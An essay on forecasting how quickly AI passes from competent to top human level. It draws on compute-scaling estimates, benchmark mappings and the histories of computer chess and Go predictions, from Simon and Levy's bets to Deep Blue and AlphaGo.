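Grace attributes the wide range of human ability to harmful mutations. Human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so the best may differ from the worst by only a little engineering. But everyone carries some harmful mutations, and a machine with a few faulty parts can perform far worse than an intact one of the same design. If this is right, people will differ widely at almost everything, and the similarity of their brains will not help forecast AI. Alexander thought this explanation left too much unexplained, because the difference between a mouse and an average person should still be far greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

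Another possibility is that brains are not built for chess. Slate Star Codex compares this to a child who owns a powerful gaming computer but can use it only to play Minecraft, and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator will be very slow however powerful the computer is. People who are good at chess may have better access to the brain's full power. If so, AI should move slowly from competent to the best human level in chess and mental arithmetic, and quickly in abilities that evolution shaped, such as vision. ImageNet provides some support for this, although naming its 1,000 categories also takes study. Alexander gave driving as a counterexample. It relies on recognising objects and moving around them, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

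A program may also be superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, so that its average falls within the human range. In 2015, for example, a Microsoft program made fewer errors than humans on ImageNet but failed on pictures that required some knowledge of context. People's mistakes came mostly from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. In 2002, the poker program PsOpti confused most of its human opponents with unconventional play, but the professional Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting its inability to model an opponent.

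Alexander was still surprised that the averages would fall in the human range so often. Part of the explanation may be that people rarely compare themselves with machines that are hopeless or unbeatable. When a system's abilities are uneven, extrapolating from its rising average can give too early a date for expert-level performance, because an expert opponent or an expert's job will expose its weakest ability. Such systems should also cross the human range quickly on narrow tests and slowly on broad tasks.

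The last possibility is that the human range really is enormous. Suppose mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach chimpanzee level would need another 45 to reach Einstein at the same rate. As weak evidence, Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. A large chimpanzee brain is 500 cubic centimetres, so the spread among the men is not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of their brains and the chimpanzee's. He also looked at brain size adjusted for body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two).

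If the range of human ability is truly wide and AI progress is linear, AI should cross it slowly in every field, including common sense and scientific planning. Alexander also noted, less comfortingly, that evolution covered this distance in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, by adding more of the same inputs.

We can't tell which explanation is right from crossing times alone, because harmful mutations and a truly wide range would both make crossings slow. The evidence so far seems strongest for uneven abilities, which could be true alongside any of the other explanations.

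### From years to computing power

Yudkowsky and Grace conflict less if the distance is measured in computing power. A distance that took decades to cross when computers improved slowly can take a few years when developers increase computing power quickly.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* estimated the width of the human range in Go. Another participant calls him Paul, and he is apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He pointed out that AI took decades to cross that range only if it starts with people who don't play. He guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with practice, so perhaps ten stones separate an unusually bad player from the best one if both have trained extensively. He also guessed that doubling a model's size is worth about one stone near the strength of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo.

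Ten stones are then ten doublings, or a factor of 2^10 = 1,024 in model size. Crossing the trained human range takes 20 years if model size doubles every two years, and five years if it doubles every six months. For a program only four stones short of its target, as Zen was against Takemiya, it takes eight years at the slower rate and two at the faster.

Both guesses are rough, and gaining a stone may take more or less scaling at lower levels than at AlphaZero's. Larger models also usually need more training, so the computing power for training grows faster than model size. If it rises with the square of model size, ten doublings in size require 20 doublings in computing power. A forecaster who knows only how fast computing power is growing should then double the times, to 40 years and 10 years.

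The same conversion applies to chess. If computers doubled in speed every two years from 1957 to 2006, the crossing took about 25 doublings. At one doubling every six months, it would have taken about 12 years if programmers had also improved their methods four times as fast.

Christiano also thought AlphaGo's progress in its final months looked so sudden largely because research effort had grown very quickly. He expected effort to grow less quickly for general AI, since investment would already be high by the time a system reached the level of an average person.

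*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar estimate for whole professions. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Redwood estimates that it grows about 15-fold a year, doubling roughly every three months. Redwood guesses that each tenfold increase raises a system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured across the members of a profession, and allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

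Suppose a profession has two million members and a system performs like the 50,000th best, who is two standard deviations above the median. The best member is about five above it. Closing that gap of three standard deviations takes 2.5 tenfold increases, or about two years. Redwood also offers a rule based on rank, in which each tenfold increase improves a system's rank by a factor of 20, so going from 50,000th to first takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about three years. Redwood expects the rank rule to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has historically improved more slowly there than the other rule implies.

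The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute is thin. Part of it comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT and 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. That is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4, so closing the same gap could take from under two years to nearly eight. Redwood's own estimate from AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, was 2 to 4, but it came from reading a graph by eye.

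Measuring the distance in computing power instead of years shows how Grace's figure of decades and a crossing of a few years can both be right. Nobody has measured the distance from a mouse to a human in computing power, so the change of unit doesn't show that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is small by comparison.

### When general models passed each human level

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate when general-purpose models go from the level of a competent human to that of the best one. They build on *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of each model's ability and each test's difficulty. In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to this scale by treating each group of human test-takers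 as if it were another model.

| Group | Who they were | Position on the scale | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | people with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | mostly people with or working towards a PhD in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | for example, a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

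On this scale, the gap between an average human and a domain expert and the gap between a domain expert and a top performer are each about two units. Models crossed the first gap in under three years, and a straight-line forecast gives about the same time for the second. This is some evidence against the idea that people from average to best are close together in ability.

The human positions are uncertain, however, because most groups have only two to four scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, two groups of experts scored 70% and 81%, and the expert score for MMLU is an estimate by the test's creators. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also left out eight of 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense that are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average human came out above the domain expert, because ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense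 tests, while the generalists had taken difficult science exams.

In late August 2026 the same group replaced the single scale with four separate abilities, in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). The dates then spread out:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had very probably passed every human group.
- On long tasks that a model has to work through by itself, such as software projects, the best models were just reaching skilled generalists. The trend would take them past committees of domain experts by mid-2027.
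- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average humans and were level with skilled generalists. The trend would reach domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028.

The fourth ability, answering older and easier questions, had no usable forecast because nobody had given those tests to recent models.

For science, this puts every model since 2023 above all the human groups, whereas on the single scale models did not pass domain experts until 2025. Few people would conclude that the 2023 models were better at chemistry than professional chemists. The tests reward breadth of recall, which suits language models. On a set of chemistry questions relevant to weapons, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%.

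The other dates are less certain than they look. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to make assumptions, for example that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Even so, four of the ten runs of their statistical model placed the human groups differently. In those runs, AI models were about to pass every group on long tasks but still below the average human on puzzles.

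*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, also from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, avoids some of this by rating the questions instead of ranking the test-takers. It uses about 16,000 questions, each with a difficulty from 0 to 5 on every dimension. A model's level is roughly the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. For a human reference, the researchers used success rates on 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds to construct an imaginary pupil at about the top 20%.

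Models passed this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all the abilities that could be compared. In 2024 and 2025 they reached level 5, which for academic subjects means knowledge from graduate study or beyond. That would be a very quick rise from good schoolchild to graduate, but only the schoolchild level is based on real people's results. A language model set the graduate level by judging how hard the questions were, and no graduates took the test for comparison.

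## Extending a trend in performance: computer chess

Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner to champion, so people had plenty of time to make forecasts while programs were at an intermediate level. Many predicted the year a program would first beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in May 1997, when it won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov.

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he and Allen Newell published the prediction the following year. It is the best-known early forecast of computer chess, but it was not based on a trend. Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Simon expected computers to write music of real aesthetic value by the same deadline. The best chess program of 1957 may have had a rating of about 800. To reach a champion's level in ten years, programs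 needed to gain around 200 points a year, at least four times as fast as they later did.

L. Stephen Coles asked Simon about his forecast in the 1960s and recounts his answer in the Dr. Dobb's article *Computer Chess*. Simon seemed embarrassed, but said he had assumed that more researchers would work on the problem. It might have been defensible to forecast ten years of intense effort, but Simon had given a deadline in calendar years.

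### Levy's bets

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500, more than half his annual salary, that it would not. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, immediately took half of McCarthy's side. Two more researchers joined later, and the stakes rose to £1,250. One of them, Seymour Papert, wanted to bet on five years instead of ten, as Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

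Levy had no trend line either. He had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier and thought McCarthy didn't realise how hard chess was. He won the bet by relying on that impression, but it also led him to underestimate how much programs would improve. In about 1973 he speculated that no program would earn his own title of International Master before the end of the century, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, which reprints part of a magazine interview with him. Programs were playing above that level by the late 1980s.

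When the ten years ended in 1978, Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ points to 1½. His rating was about 2,365, and he thought the program was at least 200 points weaker. If programs gained 40 to 50 points a year, they would need at least four or five years to catch him. In 1979 he bet $1,000 on another five years and won again. He then stopped betting because he could see that programs were making serious progress. In 1989 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

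### Why faster computers played better chess

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. Each move by one player is called a ply. At the end of each sequence of moves, the program estimates who is ahead, mostly from the pieces left on the board. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, but the program can skip sequences that cannot affect its choice. Regan explains that with the best possible skipping, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. A computer must therefore double in speed about 2.6 times to look one ply further ahead in the same time.

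In 1978 Monty Newborn, who organised the early computer chess tournaments, compared the number of positions that different programs examined in three minutes with their tournament results. His rule of thumb was that doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points, or roughly 250 points per extra ply of search. If computers doubled in speed every two years, programs would gain 50 points a year from hardware alone.

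The rule let people turn a forecast about computers into one about chess. In a 1993 newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), someone suggested that a PC program on a 100 MHz Pentium might beat Kasparov. Another participant, Richard Title, worked out that the new chip was only about four times as fast as the old one, which would raise a program rated 2,400 to 2,600 at best, still well short of Kasparov.

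But Newborn compared different programs, and the faster ones may also have been better written. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, avoided this problem by making Belle play against itself. The two sides were identical except that one searched a ply deeper.

In the first experiment (1982), Thompson used search depths from three to eight plies and played 20 games between each pair of neighbouring versions. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. The following year, he and Joe Condon tested six versions, searching four to nine plies, in every possible pairing. They again played 20 games per pairing, and the average gain was 217 points per ply. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that the gain was about 200 points per ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and smaller above that.

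Twenty games are too few to measure such a slowdown. If the shallower version scores 5 points out of 20, the Elo formula puts it 191 points behind, but the 95% range runs from about 40 to 480 points. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reanalysed the Belle experiments and five later ones on other programs and found that none could measure these differences with confidence. He estimated that each match would need at least 1,000 games, so he had the program Fritz 6 play itself 17,150 times at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The benefit of an extra ply shrank as depth increased. The deeper version won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. When Haworth recalculated the statistics, the evidence looked even stronger.

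Later programs also gain less from each successive doubling of the number of positions searched. In a self-play test of Houdini 3, a program from around 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, going from 32,000 to 64,000 added 179, and going from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. Stockfish 8 gained 14 points from doubling its thinking time on a modern computer, though this figure comes from only 100 games. The chess programming site rebel13.nl describes the same effect for Stockfish 9.

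Newborn's figure of 100 points is about right for one stretch of a curve that flattens. Programs still gained about 50 points a year for decades because programmers kept improving the software. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress, although the data are noisy. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times as fast. A forecaster who relied on Newborn's rule alone would have overestimated the gains from hardware and ignored those from software, and the two errors would have largely cancelled.

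The flattening also made some people too pessimistic. In November 1981, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reported that, according to Thompson, programs relying on sheer search might have "hit a brick wall". Thompson was less gloomy about deeper searches. In 2005 he recalled having roughly calculated in the early 1980s that a program would need to search 12 or 13 plies to contend for the world title. Belle was searching about eight plies when he made those calculations. Searching four or five more would require 10 to 13 doublings in speed. At one doubling every two years, that would take until between 2003 and 2008. Deep Blue reached about 13 plies sooner, in 1997, by running many custom chess chips in parallel.

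### Forecasts made from the middle

By the mid-1980s programs were playing at master level, strong enough to rate against people but still far below the champion. At a 1984 computing conference, a panel disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

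Levy extrapolated from programs' best performances against people in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), plotting them by year and fitting a straight line. A 1991 book by Levy and Newborn covers this work, and Jay Whitley summarised it in the 1993 newsgroup discussion. According to Whitley, the ratings ran from 1967 to 1985 and the line reached the champion's level in 1994.

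Levy, however, says in his oral history and in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he predicted 1997, the correct year. Whitley's figure seems more reliable, because he wrote it down four years before the match and could not have been influenced by the result. But Levy may have made more than one projection. His later article, Levy (1997), compares projections based on positions examined per second with projections based on rating gains per year. Either way, the extrapolation was off by at most three years.

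Levy doesn't seem to have trusted his own trend line. At the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would defeat the world champion. Levy predicted 2014, two decades later than the date Whitley reports for that line. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, predicted 1994, and David Cahlander said never. The mean of the other answers was 2005, and Whitley judged the median to be about 2000.

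Levy later explained that he had not expected Deep Blue to improve enough in the 15 months between its loss to Kasparov in February 1996 and the rematch, because for many years he had heard people predict faster progress than actually came. Simon's forecast and McCarthy's bet were good reasons to distrust optimistic guesses, but not to distrust a line through 18 years of measured ratings.

Coles drew another line, which Grace dates to 1994. He found that the best programs were gaining 40 rating points a year and the best humans two, so the lines would cross in 1997 at about 2,820. The year was exactly right, though partly by luck. His line put programs at 2,700 in 1994, but he gave the rating of the strongest one, Deep Thought II, as just over 2,550. Starting from that rating, the same rates would put the crossing in about 2001. Coles also warned that the programs' line might flatten, and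 thought that parallel hardware might bring the crossing forward to 1994.

The choice of rating scale could also shift a forecast by several years. Hitech, built by Hans Berliner's team, passed 2,400 on the US scale in 1988. With the champion at 2,800 and programs gaining 50 points a year, the forecast would be that they catch up in 1996. Levy says that US ratings ran about 150 points higher than international ones. Adjusting for this widens the gap from 400 points to 550 and moves the forecast to 1999.

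### Hyatt and the passed pawn

In Edmonton, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former world champion program Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000. By March 1993 he had changed his prediction to between 2010 and 2020.

His reason was that his program could not reliably judge isolated passed pawns, a weakness that had puzzled him for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn able to stop it, so it may reach the far side and become a queen. An isolated pawn has no friendly pawns beside it to protect it. A pawn that is both can win the game or become a burden, depending on how both sides rearrange their pieces over many moves. Hyatt could usually judge which it would be, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program had readily created such a pawn from a solid position, tied up its pieces defending it and been lucky to draw.

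Hyatt concluded that programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge. He thought tactics would let them beat masters, but not players like Kasparov.

Yet in the same discussion he estimated that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. At 40 to 50 points a year, programs would close that gap in four to seven and a half years, between 1997 and the second half of 2000, which fits his old forecast much better than his new one.

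Adjusting a trend for a known weakness risks counting it twice, because the ratings already reflect it. Programs had reached their 1993 strength while misjudging passed pawns. This weakness would have slowed their progress only if it had made them lose more rating points as they improved, and deeper search tended to reduce the points lost to such weaknesses. A program that searches two plies deeper detects sooner that it is about to lose the pawn, and it has more chances to win by tactics before the pawn matters.

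In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7 with plans that unfolded too slowly for its search to detect their purpose, and a similar approach worked against Cray Blitz a few years later. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) reported that in March 1989 Michie, who had bet against Levy in 1968, still thought top machines might be vulnerable to this style. Levy tried it against Deep Thought at the end of that year. He got a very good position in the first game but lost because, he said, the program "could just see too much".

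Hyatt was partly right about knowledge. Levy heard that IBM was adding a lot of it before the 1997 match, and Deep Blue won the second game with patient strategic play in an opening that the team had prepared thoroughly. Hyatt's larger mistake was expecting the problem to last another 17 to 27 years. Within four years, a well-funded team had overcome it well enough to win the match.

Experiments did not settle this argument. In 1990 Berliner's team reported that an extra ply raised Hitech's rating by 195 points, but concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. A year earlier, Keene had reported Berliner's prediction that computers would outplay the champion within four years. Hsu's team, also in 1990, projected a rating of 3,400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies. Regan points out that Deep Blue ended up between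 the two 1990 projections.

### How the forecasts did

Whether a forecast was early or late depends on what counts as defeating the champion. The Edmonton question did not specify whether the program had to win a match or a single game, and newsgroup members noticed this at once. Hyatt said the question was about a match. Whitley thought the program should also have the higher rating. The table compares the forecasts with 1997, when Deep Blue won, and 2006, when a program on an ordinary PC passed the best human's rating.

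| Forecast | Made in | Year given | Compared with 1997 | Compared with 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | 1967 | 30 years early | 39 years early |
| Levy's line, as Whitley reports it | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Berliner | 1989 | 1993 | 4 years early | 13 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
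| Edmonton mean, without "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
| Levy's own guess | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late | 4–14 years late |
| Coles's line | 1994 | 1997 | exact | 9 years early |

Measured against 1997, both trend lines did well, but so did the experts' median forecast. Two lines are too few to show that extrapolation beats a group's median, but it would have beaten some very well-informed individuals, including the man who drew the first line. Measured against 2006, the lines look much too early and the Edmonton mean looks almost perfect, though it averaged dates that ranged over at least 20 years.

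A program first won a match against the champion in 1997, but that date is less convincing as the year programs became better than the champion. Levy thought Kasparov was still slightly stronger. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position later found to be a draw, and in the sixth he played two well-known opening moves in the wrong order and lost quickly. If there are no draws, a program rated 50 points below its opponent wins a six-game match about 22% of the time, and one rated 150 points below wins about 7% of the time.

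Regan has also estimated ratings from the quality of the moves. By this measure, Deep Blue played at about 2,915 in the match it lost in 1996 and 2,850 in the one it won, with a margin of error of about 200 points either way. These estimates show no sign of improvement between the matches, but they don't rule out a real one.

Programs running on ordinary PCs drew matches with the champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and with Kasparov in 2003. Then the results became one-sided. In 2005 the special-purpose machine Hydra scored 5½ out of 6 against the grandmaster Michael Adams, and in 2006 the PC program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. About a decade passed between the first match win and clear superiority. Both trend lines missed 1997 by less than that, so a forecaster could lose more accuracy by defining the event vaguely than by fitting the line badly.

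People also misjudged how the milestones would be spaced. In the 1993 discussion, Don Wedding guessed that a program would first beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, as he had guessed, but it won a match just 15 months later. Steven Edwards, another participant, had won a $50 bet that a program would pass 2,400 on the US scale by the end of 1990. He went double or nothing on a program reaching champion status by the end of 1995, and lost by a year and a half.

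### The Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association provides a steadier record of progress than Deep Blue, a single expensive machine that played few public games. The association tests programs that anyone could buy, playing them against each other on standard hardware, at tournament speed, over thousands of games. According to Grace, the best rating on its list rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year. The jump that AI Impacts found in 2008, equal to four years of progress, is the only notable break in the record up to 2018.

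Part of that jump came from faster hardware. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points, more than two years of normal progress. The program Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time and also produced large jumps on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so some of the gain came from better software. The best Swedish ratings then hardly moved until 2012, by which time they were roughly back on the old trend. Anyone who raised their estimate of yearly progress because of the 2008 figures would have overestimated the gains of the next four years.

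### Why extrapolation worked in chess

Chess players had a rating scale before there were strong programs, and programs could earn ratings on it by playing in human tournaments. Forecasters could therefore use rating points to measure both how far programs were from the best humans and how fast they were improving. The level that programs had to reach hardly changed, since Coles found that the best humans gained only about two points a year. Perfect play was also far enough above that level that it didn't limit the trend. Coles warned that other goals for AI, such as language and common sense, had no comparable scale.

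Progress also came from steadily faster computers, because search turned the extra speed into playing strength without requiring a new idea each time. Levy thought the annual tournaments mattered even more, because programmers talked between rounds and went home knowing how their rivals' programs worked. So a good idea spread through the field within a year or two instead of giving one team a large and lasting lead.

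The trend held even though its cause surprised some of the experts. McCarthy had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy. When he paid up in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing, because all the real progress had come from programs that played by brute force. A forecaster could ignore the question of which approach would succeed and still get a good date from the ratings. But a forecaster in 1986 could not tell from the ratings whether better software would keep making up for the shrinking gains from faster hardware. It did for another two decades, though nobody extending the trend had a strong reason to be sure it would.

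## When new methods and more hardware break the trend: computer Go

Go programs improved steadily for decades, as chess programs did, and one forecaster who extended the trend in 2011 came within a year or two of the right date. But progress was much less regular than in chess. From 2012 to 2015 the best programs made no clear gains against top professionals, and then AlphaGo overtook those professionals in less than two years.

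### A stone a year

Grace estimated that Go programs improved by an average of about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013, with roughly half the gain coming from faster hardware. Until 2000, each year's best program could play strong teenagers for a prize, at smaller and smaller handicaps. Progress was uneven, with the record falling from 17 stones to 13 in one year and not at all in three others. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote nearly all the programs.

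The search that worked in chess did not work in Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explain that a Go position can allow more than 250 moves, so the number of possible sequences grows much faster than in chess. Judging who is ahead is also hard for a program, because that depends on which groups of stones will survive.

Programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search in about 2006. It avoids the need to judge positions. The program finishes the game many thousands of times with random moves for both sides and counts how often it wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that start with one move and 54% of those that start with another, the first move is probably better. The program then plays more of its random games from the promising moves and the replies to them. Later programs favoured obvious moves, such as saving stones from capture, over random ones.

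Pascutto writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that before this method, programs had improved at a "snail's pace" and reached only the level of an average amateur. Zen then rose from 1 dan on the KGS server in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). According to the same post, John Tromp, a researcher and amateur player, bet $1,000 in 1997 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010 by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0, but Zen beat him 3–1 in January 2012.

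After Zen's four-stone win against Takemiya that March, the handicap stopped shrinking. The match list at computer-go.info shows that the program Crazy Stone beat top-ranked professionals with four stones in 2013 and 2014, while Zen lost to the same two players with the same handicap. Crazy Stone lost with three stones in March 2015. That November another leading program, DolBaram, lost to a 7-dan professional with four stones and with five, and won only with six.

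### What people forecast

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the New York Times suggested that Go might take a hundred years or longer, according to *Notch one more for computers*. Finney (1997), in *Computers and games*, reported that players of an online betting game were more optimistic, giving about a 60% chance of a computer Go champion before 2020.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, wrote in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion level was possible within ten years. He expected brute-force search of the kind used in chess to succeed, and according to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), an article in Wired magazine, he did not think Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant role. AlphaGo reached that level within the ten years, but it used Monte Carlo techniques to do so.

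In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn extrapolated from hardware progress alone. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, had beaten an 8-dan professional, Myungwan Kim, with nine handicap stones. Kim thought eight stones would make a hard game. One of MoGo's programmers told Hearn that doubling the computing power gave a 63% win rate against the original version, which Hearn took to be worth half a stone. One stone therefore needed four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress, and eight stones needed 32 years. He noted that the estimate left out better software, which he guessed might save a decade.

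Better software mattered far more than that. Less than four years later, Zen needed only four stones against Takemiya, and it ran on four PCs instead of a supercomputer. Hearn's method allowed for a gain of about one stone in that time.

In June 2012, many of the world's leading computer scientists met to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel, a moderator asked when computers would win at Go and counted down in ten-year steps for a show of hands. Only one person in the audience chose less than ten years. The vote is weak evidence of what the audience believed, though people have since cited it as a striking failure of expert foresight. "Ten years" could have meant "about ten years" or "within ten years", many people never raised a hand, and starting from high numbers may have pushed the answers up. Ken Thompson had also just told the audience how over-optimistic everyone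 but him had been about chess, and had given a pessimistic answer about Go.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had better information. When Wired asked him in 2014 how long it would take a program to win without a handicap, he answered "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. His answer implies a gain of 0.4 stones a year, less than half the long-run rate, but it was a reasonable estimate after two years without progress. David Levy was even more pessimistic, and writes in HuffPost UK that he had long been telling people that programs would not reach champion level at Go until about 2035.

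The most accurate forecast with a specific year came from extrapolating past progress. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita used this method to predict that programs would overtake humans in four years, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016). In early 2015, Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also asked for a forecast from Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker. Bowling expected superhuman Go within five years.

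| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1997 | computer beats humans | 2097 or later | over 80 years late |
| Betting game | 1997 | computer champion | 60% before 2020 | happened |
| Hsu | 2007 | world-champion level | by 2017 | right |
| Hearn, hardware only | 2008 | as strong as an 8-dan professional | 2040 | over 20 years late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | better than humans | 2015 | 1–2 years early |
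| Turing centenary, all but one of those who answered | 2012 | computer wins at Go | 2022 or later | at least 5 years late |
| Coulom | 2014 | win without a handicap | about 2024 | 9 years late |
| Bowling | 2015 | better than humans | by 2020 | right |

Yamashita's line was partly lucky, because programs first fell behind it and then jumped ahead of it. Redrawing it in March 2015 would have given a later date. Programs had gone from a nine-stone handicap to a four-stone one in about six and a half years, or roughly three quarters of a stone a year. At that rate, they would have reached equality in about 2020. The results since 2012 alone showed no trend to extend.

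DeepMind oversimplified expert opinion. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years. The scientific paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), cites three works for a similar statement. Two are from 2000 and 2002, when "at least a decade away" was correct, and the third is the Wired article with Coulom's guess.

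### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a few good candidates. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search does not have to rely entirely on playing the game out.

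DeepMind trained them in stages. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on KGS. It picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. After a day of this, it beat the version that only imitated humans in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

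When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, the network memorised the results, because consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same winner. So DeepMind had the policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each.

During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of

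average result so far + bonus

where the bonus is larger for moves the policy network likes and shrinks each time the search tries the move. When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. After the last simulation it plays the move that it has explored most often.

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program a four-stone head start. A version running on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

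That larger version played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of the five informal games, which were played with less thinking time.

DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, so the public record was out of date for nearly four months. In March, five months after beating Fan, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one. Fan's rating was 2908 and Lee's was about 3500, a gap at which Fan would be expected to score only about 3% against Lee. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

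### How far ahead of the trend

On the day of the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He had said privately that a jump like this from a neural network would be a warning sign. He thought it suggested that current methods were getting at something fundamental in human intelligence, and that it refuted the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve.

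His figure of ten years came from DeepMind's remark about what people had expected, not from a trend. The ratings in the paper allow a rough check. The version that played Fan was rated 3140, and Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs tested, was rated 1929. On this scale 230 points are worth about one amateur rank, so the gap was a little over five ranks. That put AlphaGo about five years ahead at one rank a year, or 12 years ahead at 100 points a year, which was roughly the pace before 2012 by the estimate from European tournaments. Ten years is therefore defensible, but towards the high end.

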